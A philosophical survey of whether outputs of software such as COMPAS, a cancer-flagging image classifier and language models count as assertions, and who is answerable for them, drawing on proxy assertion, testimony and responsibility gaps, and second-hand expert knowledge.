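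Green and Michel contrast two imaginary machines. Traffic I consists of roadside cameras and a program that writes letters. A letter tells a driver that he was doing 100 km/h where the limit is 80 and must pay 50 euros, and that the letter is valid without a signature. RobotCop patrols the hard shoulder, follows the traffic and the weather, asks a speeding driver about his circumstances, and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Traffic I only signals, because nothing in its behaviour needs to be explained by beliefs or objectives. That kind of explanation is reasonable for RobotCop because it behaves like a police officer, so Green and Michel conclude that it could assert and warn on behalf of the police department. As far as they know, nobody has built it. They describe their conditions as sufficient but not necessary, so a machine might assert without meeting them.

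COMPAS is much closer to Traffic I, because it applies a formula to whatever staff enter and has no discretion over the result. A language model that reads a patient's records, asks about symptoms and selects what to report is more like RobotCop, although whether it has beliefs is still disputed.

The driver who receives a letter from Traffic I still owes 50 euros and can take the matter up with the municipality. Green and Michel explain this with the idea of a conditional commitment. Someone who asserted in October 2020 that Biden would tackle the pandemic if he won became committed, once he won, to the claim that he would tackle it, even though she had never asserted that claim on its own. Similarly, a state that taxes income at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from a person who earns $50,000, even before an official has looked at his file. A tax collector or a machine then makes the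 demand on the state's behalf.

### Speaking through someone else

Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, gives the example of Kevin Lewis, Barack Obama's spokesman, who denied in 2017 that Obama or any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. The denial committed Obama as if Obama had made it himself. This requires the principal (here Obama) to authorise the spokesperson. The audience must also understand how spokespeople work and know that this one has authority to speak for this principal.

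A spokesperson doesn't have to believe what she says on the principal's behalf, or have evidence for it. To be sincere in her role, she only has to believe that she is saying what the principal wants said. In Ludwig's example, if a spokesman for Richard Nixon thought the statement he was giving was false, and Nixon knew it was, Nixon would be the one open to a charge of lying.

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) proposes treating computer-generated speech like the speech of a proxy who isn't fit to bear responsibility for it. His example of such a proxy is a young girl whose father sends her to buy flour. One of the systems he discusses gives doctors a morning update on a baby in intensive care, drawing on the baby's history and instrument readings and using the clinicians' own vocabulary. No person has composed the update, so Nickel calls the system a "speech actant",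 his term for any original source of a message, human or not.

A plain thermometer doesn't qualify, because it makes no inferences and combines no information. Translation software doesn't either, because it only conveys an existing message. A risk score falls somewhere between the thermometer and the morning update. COMPAS combines information too, but the word it outputs comes from a list that somebody wrote in advance.

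Nickel also argues that machine speech can be insincere in a sense. He imagines a coffee company that pays engineers to make a navigation system send drivers past its shops while claiming to show the fastest route. A clinic's software supplier could likewise set the threshold low to sell more biopsies. In both cases, the deceivers would be people. Nickel therefore assigns ultimate responsibility for artificial speech to people, companies or nobody.

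Chirag Arora develops the proxy view for machines in general. Arora holds that some machines make proxy assertions for their designers or for whoever deployed them, and rejects the idea that a machine asserts something merely because its speech sounds and functions like a person's. Arora's account would cover the classifier, since, as Williams and Bayne point out, it counts even talking clocks and thermometers as proxies.

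### What a manufacturer has claimed

Williams and Bayne object that a typical conversation with a chatbot has no obvious principal. The chatbot's sentences, unlike a recording of "please mind the gap" or a brother's message read out by a phone, are produced by an algorithm without any person's direct involvement. They concede that a police department can stand behind everything its own system issues. The objection is therefore mainly about general-purpose chatbots, and it might fail for a validated medical device. The manufacturer has put its name on the device, tested it on scans with known diagnoses, and published an intended use, which states what the device is for and which patients and users it is meant for.

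Suppose the manufacturer states that the classifier helps oncologists choose which lesions to biopsy in adults. The principal is then easy to name, but what it has claimed is harder to say. In the hospital where 5% of patients have cancer, about two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. If each flag were the manufacturer's assertion that the lesion is malignant, most of its assertions there would be false, and no sensible company would authorise assertions it could have predicted would be mostly false. It makes more sense to read a flag as meaning "this lesion deserves a closer look", which would be true for every flagged patient. So the manufacturer may well have claimed something about the patient's scan, but an oncologist who tells the patient that the lesion is malignant has claimed more than the manufacturer did.

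The answer could be different for another product. If a company sold software that diagnosed cancer without a doctor, and 99 in 100 of its diagnoses were correct, the company would find it hard to deny that it had made a claim about each patient. It would expect some of those claims to be wrong, just as an author can vouch for every sentence of a long book and still expect to find a few mistakes. A company's claim depends on what it authorised the software to do, and the product's stated intended use is a fairly good record of that.

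Green and Michel's account of conditional commitments explains how a company could be committed to a claim about a patient it has never heard of. The company makes a general claim about a certain kind of scan, and becomes committed to a claim about a particular scan whenever the software flags one. If the hospital uses the classifier on children, the condition isn't met and the company isn't committed. Ludwig similarly allows a principal to disavow anything a spokesperson says beyond her authority. He notes that the Trump administration was not held to its spokesman Sean Spicer's claim that Hitler hadn't used chemical weapons.

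Ludwig thinks that groups can make proxy assertions that none of their members believe. If he is right, a company could make a claim about a patient even if nobody there believes anything about that patient. He imagines a chess club that will meet at the library if the location is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. A different third of the members rejects each condition, so each passes by a two-thirds majority. The club then announces that the library meets all three, although no member thinks so. According to Ludwig, the announcement is sincere if the members are jointly committed to acting on it.

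That test points to the hospital more than to the manufacturer. When the classifier flags a scan, the manufacturer does nothing about the patient, but the hospital books a biopsy. It doesn't book surgery, as it might if it had accepted that he had cancer. So the hospital seems committed to the claim that he needs a biopsy, and the oncologist is still the only principal for the diagnosis.

Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, says in its guide that the risk scales cannot identify a particular high-risk individual, so it has disowned in advance any claim that a given defendant is high risk. A corrections agency could adopt the claim by writing "high risk" in its own report on a defendant. The judge could then attribute the claim to the agency and question its staff.

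Ludwig's requirement about the audience causes another difficulty. The oncologist knows whose software she is using, but the patient has probably never heard of the company, so a flag might be the company's claim to the oncologist but not to the patient.

Williams and Bayne take their other objection to the proxy view from Butlin and Viebahn. Some human proxies are only conduits who read from a script, and the principal alone makes the assertion. Others are free to interpret the principal's position, and they make their own assertions about what the principal believes. If chatbots are conduits, the proxy view doesn't explain why they seem so much more than talking clocks. If they interpret their principals, they need the understanding, attitudes and openness to sanction that they lack according to the original objections.

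This is a serious problem for the proxy view of language models, but not of fixed predictors, because a risk score doesn't seem to be more than a conduit. Northpointe wrote the word "high" and decided which ranks would display it. A risk score does differ from a recording, because the people who wrote "high" knew nothing about Loomis, whereas whoever recorded "please mind the gap" knew about the gap. Northpointe's position is therefore better described as a conditional commitment than as a script.

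Suppose the hospital has a language model write a report around the classifier's output. Ludwig says that when a spokesperson chooses her own words, the principal is committed to the gist but can disavow the details. The hospital might then have to stand by "your scan needs follow-up" but be free to disown the word "aggressive" if the model added it. A patient reading the report can't tell which words the hospital has to stand by. A human spokesperson would also have some idea of what the hospital would want left out, whereas with a model the hospital has to rely on testing and on someone checking the text.

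Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, would not accept software as a proxy, because proxies must be autonomous agents who accept their role, not instruments. A dog may make its owner liable for damage, but it doesn't act on his behalf. On this view, an institution that displays a score either makes the claim itself, using the software as a tool, or makes no claim. Löhr raises a different worry in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, that responsibility in speech is directed from one party to another, so naming an owner may not supply what the hearer is missing. This is close to what Sparrow and Flenady call the testimony gap.

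### The professional as spokesperson

The proxy might instead be the clinician or the judge, voicing a claim that belongs to a vendor, a hospital or a court system. One test is whether the speaker could sensibly add that she disagrees. Green and Michel note that a person who announces that the city council has approved money for a bus station may have voted against it. She could say so without contradicting the announcement. An oncologist can't sensibly say "the lesion is malignant, but I don't think it is", so when she speaks in the ordinary way, she speaks for herself.

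The clinician could become the hospital's proxy by saying, for example, "the hospital's screening programme has classed your scan as positive", but only if the hospital had authorised her to announce its results and the patient understood that she was doing so. On Garcia-Godinez's view, being employed by the hospital isn't enough, because an employee's conduct is her own even though the employer may have to bear its costs. The case for treating her as the vendor's proxy is weaker still, because the vendor sold the hospital a product and never asked her to speak for it.

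A listener may not be able to tell in which role someone is speaking. Ludwig describes an interview in which Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a spokeswoman for Donald Trump, was asked whether Trump rejected Obama's denial about surveillance. She answered that she herself wasn't "buying" it and that she could not speak for the president on the question. Viewers could easily take her opinion for Trump's, yet he remained free to disown it. An oncologist who says "we're seeing a malignancy" may create the same uncertainty without meaning to. If the biopsy finds no cancer, she can say that "we" meant the hospital's software, and the hospital can say that diagnosis is her job.

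A judge can't be Northpointe's proxy when he makes a finding. According to Garcia-Godinez, a principal can authorise only what it has the power to do itself, so a person who doesn't own a house can't authorise an agent to sell it. Northpointe has no power to make findings in a Wisconsin court, so it can't authorise a judge to make them on its behalf.

The state is a better candidate because it acts through its courts, so a sentence is plausibly the state's act as well as the judge's. But the state doesn't tell the judge what to find. Garcia-Godinez mentions a jury foreperson, who reports a verdict the jury has already reached. A judge sitting alone who calls a defendant a high risk has no earlier decision to report. Unlike the council's spokesperson, he could not add that he personally disagrees. If a legislature ordered judges to adopt the COMPAS category as their finding, judges would be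 much more like forepersons, and it would be reasonable to direct complaints about the category to the legislature.

Even if a professional is speaking as a proxy, they can be responsible along with the principal. Garcia-Godinez analyses a proxy action as two events, the principal's authorisation and the proxy's execution. Since the action needs both, the principal and the proxy share the blame for wrongdoing, unless one of them has an excuse such as ignorance that wasn't their fault. If an owner sells a defective house through an estate agent, and both knew or ought to have known about the defect, both are to blame, and sharing the blame doesn't halve it for either of them.

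The duty to compensate follows a different rule. It falls on the principal if the proxy stayed within her authority and on the proxy if she exceeded it, although a principal who supervised her badly may also owe compensation. Suppose a hospital authorises its oncologists to tell flagged patients that they need a biopsy. If an oncologist tells a patient exactly that, the hospital is the author of the statement and should compensate him for any resulting harm. If she tells him that he has cancer and he gives up his job, she has exceeded her authority, and on this theory she must compensate him. The law has its own rules about who pays, including when a manufacturer does.

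Garcia-Godinez is harder on spokespeople than Ludwig, who doesn't expect them to have evidence for what they say. The two views are compatible, because someone can help to mislead an audience without lying herself. The difference matters more for a doctor than for a press secretary, since patients expect doctors to know how reliable a test result is. If an oncologist knows that two-thirds of the flags at her hospital are false alarms, and presents one to a patient as a finding of cancer, she is to blame for misleading him even if the hospital told her to say it.

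## Whether a claim needs a person who answers for it

The maker of a risk tool can disown any claim about a particular defendant, and a judge can pass the score on without vouching for it. If both do, nobody has claimed that the defendant is a high risk. It isn't obvious that this matters, since a patient whose scan a classifier has flagged might only want to know how often such flags are right, and not care who stands behind this one. Sparrow and Flenady think he should care. In their view, a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything until some person accepts responsibility for it.

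### The argument for a testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert something is to act, and only someone whom others can hold responsible for the act can perform it.
2. Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for anything.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. An output that is not testimony gives no reason for belief or action unless a person vouches for it.
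5. So a machine's output justifies belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

Sparrow and Flenady never state (4) in this form. They claim that machines cannot testify and that "correspondingly" machines' outputs provide no reasons. Assumption (4) would connect these two claims, and it is the easiest step to doubt.

They take (1) from Brandom, who holds that the meaning of a claim lies in what follows from it and what it rules out, not in a mental picture of what it describes. Someone who says that a pipe is wholly made of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. She could still claim that it is wholly copper and also wholly aluminium, though no pipe can be both. She would be doing something wrong, and Brandom thinks such wrongs are possible only where people keep track of one another's commitments and hold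 one another to them.

The commitments extend to what the speaker does. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't try to grab a favourite toy and flee. The child doesn't understand what the words mean. Similarly, if an oncologist told a patient that his lesion was malignant and then sent him home without arranging anything, he might wonder whether she had meant it.

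Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot be responsible because we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine her feeling remorse. We tell remorse from irritation by her face and tone of voice. If something that looked like a filing cabinet claimed to feel remorse, nobody would know how to check. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but say that their argument works with any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents. That seems right, and hardly anyone would dispute (2) for COMPAS and the image classifier.

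Language models are a harder case for (1), because they can trace many of the inferences that Brandom describes. Sparrow and Flenady concede that ChatGPT can sometimes report that a red thing is coloured and isn't green. But they say it cannot stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to stop. The first point is weak, since self-driving software does stop at red lights. The argument therefore depends on responsibility, and a critic could reply that a program which reliably drew the right conclusions and acted on them would understand "red" even if no one could blame it.

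Sparrow and Flenady mention that writers on medical AI are anxious to keep a person responsible for diagnosis and treatment, and that AI outputs can help decide who goes to prison, but they don't work through a clinical or courtroom case. They say more about war, where many people object to weapons that choose whom to kill. Software that only listed targets would be no better if soldiers routinely attacked everyone on the list, although the software would make no decisions and only supply what looked like information. A judge who refused probation to everyone with a COMPAS score of 8 or more would be using the score much as those soldiers use the list.

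One of their two warnings is that AI may prevent people from attributing testimony to anyone. People can easily overlook this because somebody, perhaps a designer, manufacturer or regulator, has usually vouched for a machine before it reaches its users. Users think they are relying on the machine when they are relying on that person. But someone who vouches for a machine in general may have said nothing about the case at hand. For example, a defendant who traces his score back to Northpointe finds that the company made a claim about the instrument but not about him.

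The other warning is that naming someone to answer for an unattributed claim can unfairly hold that person to something they never asserted. Suppose a hospital makes the oncologist on duty responsible for every flag, although she can't check how the classifier reached it. The patient now has someone to question, but only because the hospital has assigned the oncologist claims that she never made and perhaps couldn't defend.

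A person who vouches for a machine's output can also be challenged to justify it, and "the machine said so" is no justification. Sparrow and Flenady, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell, call it at best an exculpation, an attempt to escape blame. To justify the claim, she has to give reasons for trusting the machine. She needn't fully explain how it works, and it may be enough that a person with a record of sound judgement has watched it perform reliably over time. Her community decides whether she was entitled to vouch for the output, and it can later change its mind.

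Brandom models this on the common law, in which a judge who departs from precedent must justify the departure to later judges, who may reject it. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that people can cover the testimony gap but never close it. This conclusion may be too general to single out machines, because a community can also discover that it was wrong to trust a human expert.

### Accidents and retractions

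The idea of a testimony gap comes from an older argument about harm. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn while in use create a responsibility gap. People ordinarily blame someone for an event only if she had some control over it and could have foreseen it, and when a learning machine is involved, there may be no one who meets either condition.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes Matthias's example of a lift system that analyses traffic in an office tower and adjusts itself to reduce waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own parameters since the sale, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for something else,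 such as selling the lifts without an adequate warning.

Critics such as Tigard (2021) reply that there is no responsibility gap in cases like this. As Löhr reports the objection, sometimes things go wrong through no one's fault, and otherwise the fault lies with a company that tested too little or a driver who wasn't paying attention. On this view, the executive was unlucky. The best-known real case doesn't clearly support either side. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg. Many philosophers described her death as falling into a responsibility gap, yet the human driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The driver's plea established her legal responsibility, but it doesn't show that she had enough control to deserve all the blame.

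The accident reply works well for a false flag. In the hospital described earlier, the classifier performs exactly as its makers said it would and still wrongly flags 95 of the 950 patients without cancer. Unless the hospital set the threshold carelessly, those patients have no more reason to blame anybody than the executive has.

But suppose the oncologist told him he had cancer. Even if the error was an accident and nobody is to blame, he can reasonably expect someone to answer for the false statement by withdrawing it, telling him what it was based on and correcting his record. So even if Tigard's reply removes the gap in blame, it doesn't show that there is always someone who can take a claim back.

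The two gaps also have different causes. Matthias's argument depends on the machine having learned things its makers couldn't foresee. COMPAS doesn't learn, and Northpointe could work out any defendant's score by hand, so Northpointe clearly controls the formula. There can still be a testimony gap, because a company can control every output of its product without making a claim about the person the output describes.

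### Claims owed to a particular listener

Löhr thinks that chatbots create a responsibility gap that is harder to close than the one created by lifts or cars. The whole community can hold a drunk driver accountable for injuring a pedestrian. But if Anna tells Ben that the bank is open on Sundays, she is responsible to Ben in particular for the claim being true and for having a good reason to make it. He can demand an apology if he finds the doors locked, whereas a stranger who hears the story normally can't. Löhr calls it a *speech act responsibility gap* when a listener can find nobody who is responsible to him in this way.

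Löhr doesn't accept that the company behind a chatbot can fill the gap as its principal. He imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant whose manual warns that it will make mistakes for about a year while it adapts to its owner. Amazon answers for some of what the device does. It owes the owner an apology if he orders chocolate and gets socks, and it must deal with racist remarks or a device that never improves. But if Alexa tells him that the sun is shining when it isn't, or agrees to turn on the oven at six and forgets, Löhr thinks a complaint to Amazon would be misplaced, because its technicians would find a working machine that was still learning. Alexa has apparently told the owner something, or promised him something, but no human being has the relation to him that a speaker would have.

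Löhr thinks the accident reply can't remove the gap, because the gap is about who owes what to whom. We can describe a late lift without mentioning responsibility, but he argues that describing an assertion or a promise requires saying that somebody has become committed.

So he thinks people must either broaden the notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or conclude that chatbots don't speak, in which case nobody has the words to describe what they do. He prefers to broaden the notion, and says that Tigard has suggested something similar for other AI systems.

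Neither option is quite as Löhr presents it. If people used the word "responsible" more widely, the owner could say that Alexa owes him an apology, but Alexa would still lose nothing by apologizing, which was the original reason for doubting that a machine can be accountable. People also have ways to describe sentences that nobody asserts, such as Green and Michel's "verbal signalling" or the comparison with a clock or a parrot. These descriptions may be incomplete, but they don't leave the output completely mysterious.

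Löhr's case against the company also depends on the product continuing to learn after it is sold. The image classifier and COMPAS have fixed weights, so their makers can't argue that the product changed after the sale. A classifier that each hospital retrained on its own patients' data would be closer to Alexa.

His point about direction does apply to medicine and sentencing, though. An oncologist who tells a patient "the lesion is malignant" is answerable to him for the truth of that claim, and for that claim there is no gap. A patient who has only read the flag on a screen has no one who has told him this and must answer to him for it. The manufacturer's validation study may give him excellent grounds for worry, but it was written for hospitals and regulators, and no one who wrote it owes him an explanation of his scan.

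### Reading an output as one reads a thermometer

The instrument view rejects the assumption, made so far, that a listener needs a speaker. It holds that a reliable output justifies belief in the way a thermometer reading does. Cappelen and Dever describe a version of this view, which they call "No-Content-Just-Evidence", as a rival to their own approach. For example, a program called StopSignDetector has been trained on photographs that people labelled as showing stop signs or not. Its users can treat its output as evidence that there is a stop sign without supposing that the output means anything about stop signs.

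At the hospital, a flag raises a patient's chance of cancer from 5% to about 32%. That figure depends only on the classifier's error rates and the prevalence of cancer, so it would be the same even if no one at the hospital or the manufacturer accepted responsibility for the flag.

That is a serious problem for (4), the assumption that an output gives no reason for belief unless somebody vouches for it. Nobody vouches for smoke, yet it is a reason to think that something is burning. Sparrow and Flenady partly concede the point. They agree with Brandom that a listener can infer from a reliable parrot's squawk that something red is nearby. They also say that a person may watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that the outputs track something and form beliefs accordingly, and that he is responsible for those beliefs.

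If forming a belief in this way counts as accepting responsibility for the output, then (5) is true whenever anyone believes something because of a machine, so it rules nothing out. If it doesn't count, (5) implies that smoke isn't evidence of fire until someone vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady need a reading between these two, and the most plausible one is about what a listener can do with an output.

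Brandom points out that when a person says something is red, the listener can use *what she says* as a premise. When the parrot squawks, the listener can use only the fact that its squawks correlate with red things. The flag likewise supports only the conclusion that there is a 32% chance of cancer, and whatever follows from that. If the oncologist says "the lesion is malignant", the patient can conclude that it may spread and that he needs treatment.

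The patient also has to learn the classifier's error rates from somebody. He didn't test the classifier, and the oncologist probably didn't either, so Sparrow and Flenady are right here that trust in a machine usually rests on trust in people. But those people vouch for the test, and a test with published error rates can give the patient a reason to worry even though nobody has vouched for his result. The instrument view therefore explains why he may believe that he could have cancer, but it doesn't identify anyone who could retract the flag.

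The view fits flags better than sentences. Freiman (2023) rejects it for conversational AI because the view focuses on perceiving signs and indicators, whereas users respond to content in natural language. Freiman also denies that beliefs acquired from these systems are based on testimony. A hospital can count how many of its 140 flags were correct, but a language model may describe a lesion in a sentence it has never produced before. That sentence has a track record only if someone decides which other sentences to count with it.

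Jülich's *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) cites Saxena's *Assertion without a Speaker* (2026) for an instrument-based account of beliefs acquired from language models, and quotes Saxena's remark that nothing attaches "the address of a ground" to a given output. A pathologist's report refers to a slide that a second pathologist can examine. A model's overall accuracy gives a reader some reason to believe its next sentence, but doesn't show what that sentence is based on.

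Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, rejects a fallback position for defenders of chatbots. The defender grants that language models lack beliefs and intentions, and calls their statements *quasi-assertions* rather than assertions, but maintains that people get knowledge from the models just as they do from human speakers. Freiman and Miller's example is an airport announcement, which informs passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes it.

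Almotahari replies that people typically pass on knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker has *discursive respect* for her listener, a disposition to give proper weight to what he wants from the conversation and to speak accordingly. A listener who benefits from this respect owes it in return, and if he doesn't give it, he is mooching. But nobody owes a present-day language model such respect. Almotahari concludes that the model has none for us, and so can't be a cooperative speaker or make assertions. Calling its outputs quasi-assertions doesn't help, because quasi-assertion either depends on cooperation, in which case models can't do it either, or is a different way of transmitting knowledge.

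The argument depends on the claim that we owe these models nothing, which someone who takes their interests seriously would contest. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't make the models' outputs worthless. Almotahari suggests that models might resemble reliable clocks, which are indicators rather than informants. If so, (3) is true, because machines can't assert, but (4) is false, because people can still learn from them. This also seems the best position on fixed predictors.

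*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the missing speaker can be found among the people whose words or diagnoses trained the program. A language model learns from people's testimony without acquiring their standing as testifiers, and training tends to preserve the general patterns of a practice better than it preserves who said what, on what basis and subject to which objections. The doctors who labelled the classifier's training scans influenced this patient's flag, but they can't answer for it because their claims were about other patients.

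*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis in social epistemology, explores modelling AI systems as testifiers even though they probably lack the communicative intentions that testimony usually requires. This approach might help determine when a patient should trust a program, but it wouldn't give the patient a person to question.

### Accepting responsibility and having grounds

Jülich accepts Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion that outputs serve as justifications only where someone accepts responsibility for them, but adds that accepting responsibility doesn't provide grounds for believing them. If the hospital's medical director signed a statement taking personal responsibility for every flag, the patient would know whom to question, but his chance of cancer would still be 32%. Conversely, a thorough validation study might give excellent grounds for trusting a classifier that nobody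 was willing to answer for.

A signature can be indirect evidence. If the director would lose her post over a bad classifier, her willingness to sign suggests that she has looked into it. But her signature is evidence only to the extent that she knows something about the classifier, and it is no longer evidence if the hospital's lawyers told her to sign. Sparrow and Flenady can accept most of this, since they require the person who vouches to have reasons for trusting the machine. Still, their claim that vouching turns an output into something that might serve as a justification is misleading if it suggests that the vouching itself provides the justification.

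Jülich proposes that a machine should assert or deny something about high-stakes matters, including health and liberty, only if it can produce a certificate of its grounds. An auditor must be able to check the certificate, and the people affected must be able to challenge it. Without a certificate, the machine must return "Undetermined", which means that it isn't entitled to assert or deny the claim, though the claim may still be true or false. Jülich adapts the idea from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that one may claim that a number with a certain property exists only after constructing such a number.

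The simplest certificate covers whether a score reaches a threshold τ. Suppose an auditor can verify that the score lies between ℓ and u, allowing for rounding errors and small variations in the input. The machine may then assert that the score reaches the threshold if ℓ ≥ τ, and deny it if u < τ. Otherwise the result is undetermined. For example, if a classifier flags scans at 0.50 and the verified range for one scan is 0.47 to 0.55, it may neither assert nor deny that the score reaches the threshold, even if it computed 0.52.

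Such a certificate covers only a claim about the program's own calculation. For claims about the world, Jülich also requires public records and findings. In his hypothetical example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary corruptly awarded oil leases. The declared standard requires, among other things, a benefit worth at least $500,000. At first the records show only that the benefit was worth between $300,000 and $800,000, and no finding links it to the leases, so the chatbot returns "Undetermined". Later a congressional committee finds that the secretary took payments in exchange for favourable terms, and new records narrow the value to between $760,000 and $840,000. Once the other elements are also met, the chatbot may assert the charge. A citizen can accept the committee's finding and still ask who set the $500,000 threshold, and why.

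This test is stricter than the instrument view's, because reliability describes a class of cases and Jülich wants grounds that settle the particular claim. A flag with a predictive value of 32% could not support "the lesion is malignant", though a pathologist's report might. How hard it is to certify "high risk" depends on what it means. If it means a rank of 8 or more in a named norm group, a certificate could list the defendant's answers, the weights and the group, and he could dispute each of them. If it means he will probably reoffend, the certificate would need a measured rate and a defence of the choice of comparison group. Jülich allows statistical guarantees to contribute where the declared rules include a sound inference from them to the claim. If it means he is dangerous, there may be nothing suitable to put in the certificate.

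Jülich also proves that if every verdict must have an adequate certificate, a machine that always answers yes or no, and never "Undetermined", amounts to a procedure for settling every case within its scope. Where no such procedure exists, its makers can avoid "Undetermined" only by issuing some verdicts without certificates, treating a failure to establish the claim as a refutation, or excluding the hard cases. Hospitals could easily mistake a failure to establish cancer for a refutation. Of the 860 patients whom the classifier doesn't flag, five have cancer, so the absence of a flag is good news but doesn't establish that a patient is healthy.

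Jülich demands more of machines than of people because a journalist or an expert can usually be identified and held to account afterwards, through corrections, liability and loss of reputation. A machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody accountable for it, so its grounds must come with it. This reason seems weaker when an oncologist endorses the output, since the patient can then ask her for the grounds. But if the algorithm's flag is all she has, she can't give the patient any grounds beyond those shown on the screen.

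Jülich acknowledges that certificates have limits. They show that a claim meets a declared standard, but the standard may be unfair, or the committee behind a finding may be corrupt. Withholding a verdict can also do harm. A benefits office with a statutory deadline has to decide a claim even if the machine returns "Undetermined", and a judge has to pass some sentence. Groups on whom there is little data may also receive "Undetermined" more often. Nor can a certificate justify the choices it records. A defendant could learn from it that Northpointe labels ranks of 8 and above "high" and that the agency chose his norm group, but if he asked why the cutoff was there, a person would have to answer.

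## When a professional may assert what only the software supports

Whether an oncologist should endorse a software flag she can't defend depends partly on an older dispute about doctors who repeat what a colleague told them.

### A diagnosis at second hand

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey published the central example in 2011. Matilda, an oncologist with fifteen years' experience, orders an ultrasound and an MRI scan for Derek, who has intense abdominal pain. The results arrive on her day off, so Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy briefly tells Matilda, correctly, that he has pancreatic cancer, but gives no details or reasons. Matilda then tells Derek, with an apology for the bad news, that he has pancreatic cancer.

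Lackey thinks that Matilda knows Derek has cancer, because Nancy is reliable and Matilda has good reason to trust her. But Matilda's knowledge is *second-hand*, since it comes only from Nancy's word, and *isolated*, since she knows almost nothing else about the diagnosis. Lackey concludes that Matilda shouldn't have asserted it flatly, because as Derek's oncologist she ought to be able to explain it at least partly, for instance by saying what the scans showed or why she had ruled out other conditions. If Derek asks how large the tumour is, she can only reply that someone told her he has cancer. Anderson (2020), in *Knowledge and Assertion*, quotes a later passage in which Lackey says that Derek could then feel "epistemically cheated". Lackey sees no such problem if Matilda mentions the diagnosis to her husband over dinner (leaving confidentiality aside), so she objects to Matilda's saying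 it as an expert.

If Lackey is right, knowing something doesn't always entitle a person to assert it. That is compatible with Williamson's norm, which requires knowledge for assertion but doesn't claim that knowledge is enough. Lackey also rejects Williamson's norm, but because of other cases, in which a speaker properly asserts what the evidence supports without believing it.

Anderson replies that Matilda doesn't know the diagnosis. Cancers differ in stage, tumour type and risk of spreading, and on this view an oncologist who can't say whether Derek needs surgery or chemotherapy doesn't really know that he has cancer. This seems too strict, because Derek can't answer those questions either when he gets home, yet he seems to know that he has cancer. Anderson could demand more of an oncologist than of a patient, but that extra demand looks much like the expert's duty that Lackey describes.

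In *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, Benton argues that our reactions to the example depend on details it leaves open. Derek may want the opinion of any competent oncologist, or he may want Matilda's in particular. If he wants hers, she misleads him by seeming to offer it. Benton then changes the story so that Nancy is a fellow oncologist and sits in on the appointment. Matilda says the same words on the same grounds, but Nancy can answer Derek's questions, and Benton no longer finds anything wrong. He infers that Matilda's grounds were never the problem. At most, Derek is entitled to have someone in the conversation who can explain the results.

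Benton considers turning this into a norm, under which an expert may flatly assert a diagnosis only if she knows it and has good reason to believe that someone present can explain it. He thinks even this norm is too strict. Matilda could give Derek only the diagnosis, admit that she hasn't yet reviewed all the results, and arrange another appointment to go through them. If Derek still resented it, Benton thinks his complaint would be moral or professional, because doctors should break bad news compassionately and at a time when the patient can learn more. Lackey considered a similar admission and thought that Derek would still be right to resent the diagnosis.

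A broader objection is that experts make such assertions constantly. *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (Bird and Hills, 2024) describes a family doctor who orders blood tests because she suspects a lingering infection. The laboratory instead finds a low red cell count, and she tells the patient that he is anaemic. Her knowledge is second-hand, and it is isolated because she had seen no other sign of anaemia, but she has done nothing wrong.

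To answer the objection that she is excused because she couldn't have interpreted the blood sample herself, Bird and Hills add a haematologist who could have. The haematologist's laboratory sends her only the result when the analysis is straightforward, and otherwise sends the data for her to interpret. She would reach the same result in every straightforward case, so checking the data would waste her time. Bird and Hills also mention Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, who briefed the public during the Covid pandemic on figures analysed mostly by other people. Whitty had many critics, but according to Bird and Hills none of them complained that he was presenting other people's analysis.

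Bird and Hills think Lackey's view would also lead to an absurd conversation. Matilda could tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer, since the hospital's statistics show how reliable Nancy is. She could agree that whatever Nancy knows is true, but she would have to refuse to tell him that he has cancer.

They suggest two reasons why some readers nevertheless side with Lackey. One is that a patient who pays a specialist's high fees expects her to do the work herself, while a patient in a national health service may care only that somebody competent did it. The other is that Matilda's credentials show that she is good at diagnosing cancer, but not that she is good at choosing whom to believe. Derek might therefore learn from her that he has cancer without being in a position to know that he has learned it.

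### A classifier in the colleague's place

Suppose that Matilda gets the diagnosis from an image classifier instead of from Nancy. At the hospital described earlier, only 32% of flags are correct, so she wouldn't know that a flagged lesion was malignant. To test the philosophical positions, we need a more accurate program, so suppose that biopsies confirm 99 of every 100 lesions it flags and that Matilda has no other evidence.

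Benton's solution of bringing the colleague into the room no longer works, because the classifier can't explain its flag to Derek. In another of his variations, Nancy can't attend and sends Rachel, an oncologist who has also reviewed the results. A hospital could similarly ask a radiologist to look at every flagged scan. But the radiologist would give her own reasons, which might have nothing to do with why the program flagged the scan. If she saw nothing suspicious, nobody could explain the flag.

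The haematologist's case is more favourable to software. Bird and Hills note that automated systems increasingly do the straightforward analyses, and they don't think this makes her assertion improper. However, she would have reached the same result herself, and the laboratory refers difficult cases to her. A classifier that handled obvious lesions and referred the others to Matilda would fit this pattern, if it could identify the difficult ones. The pattern doesn't cover a classifier that detected cancers no oncologist could see. Hospitals have a strong reason to want such a classifier, but its results are the ones their doctors are least able to defend.

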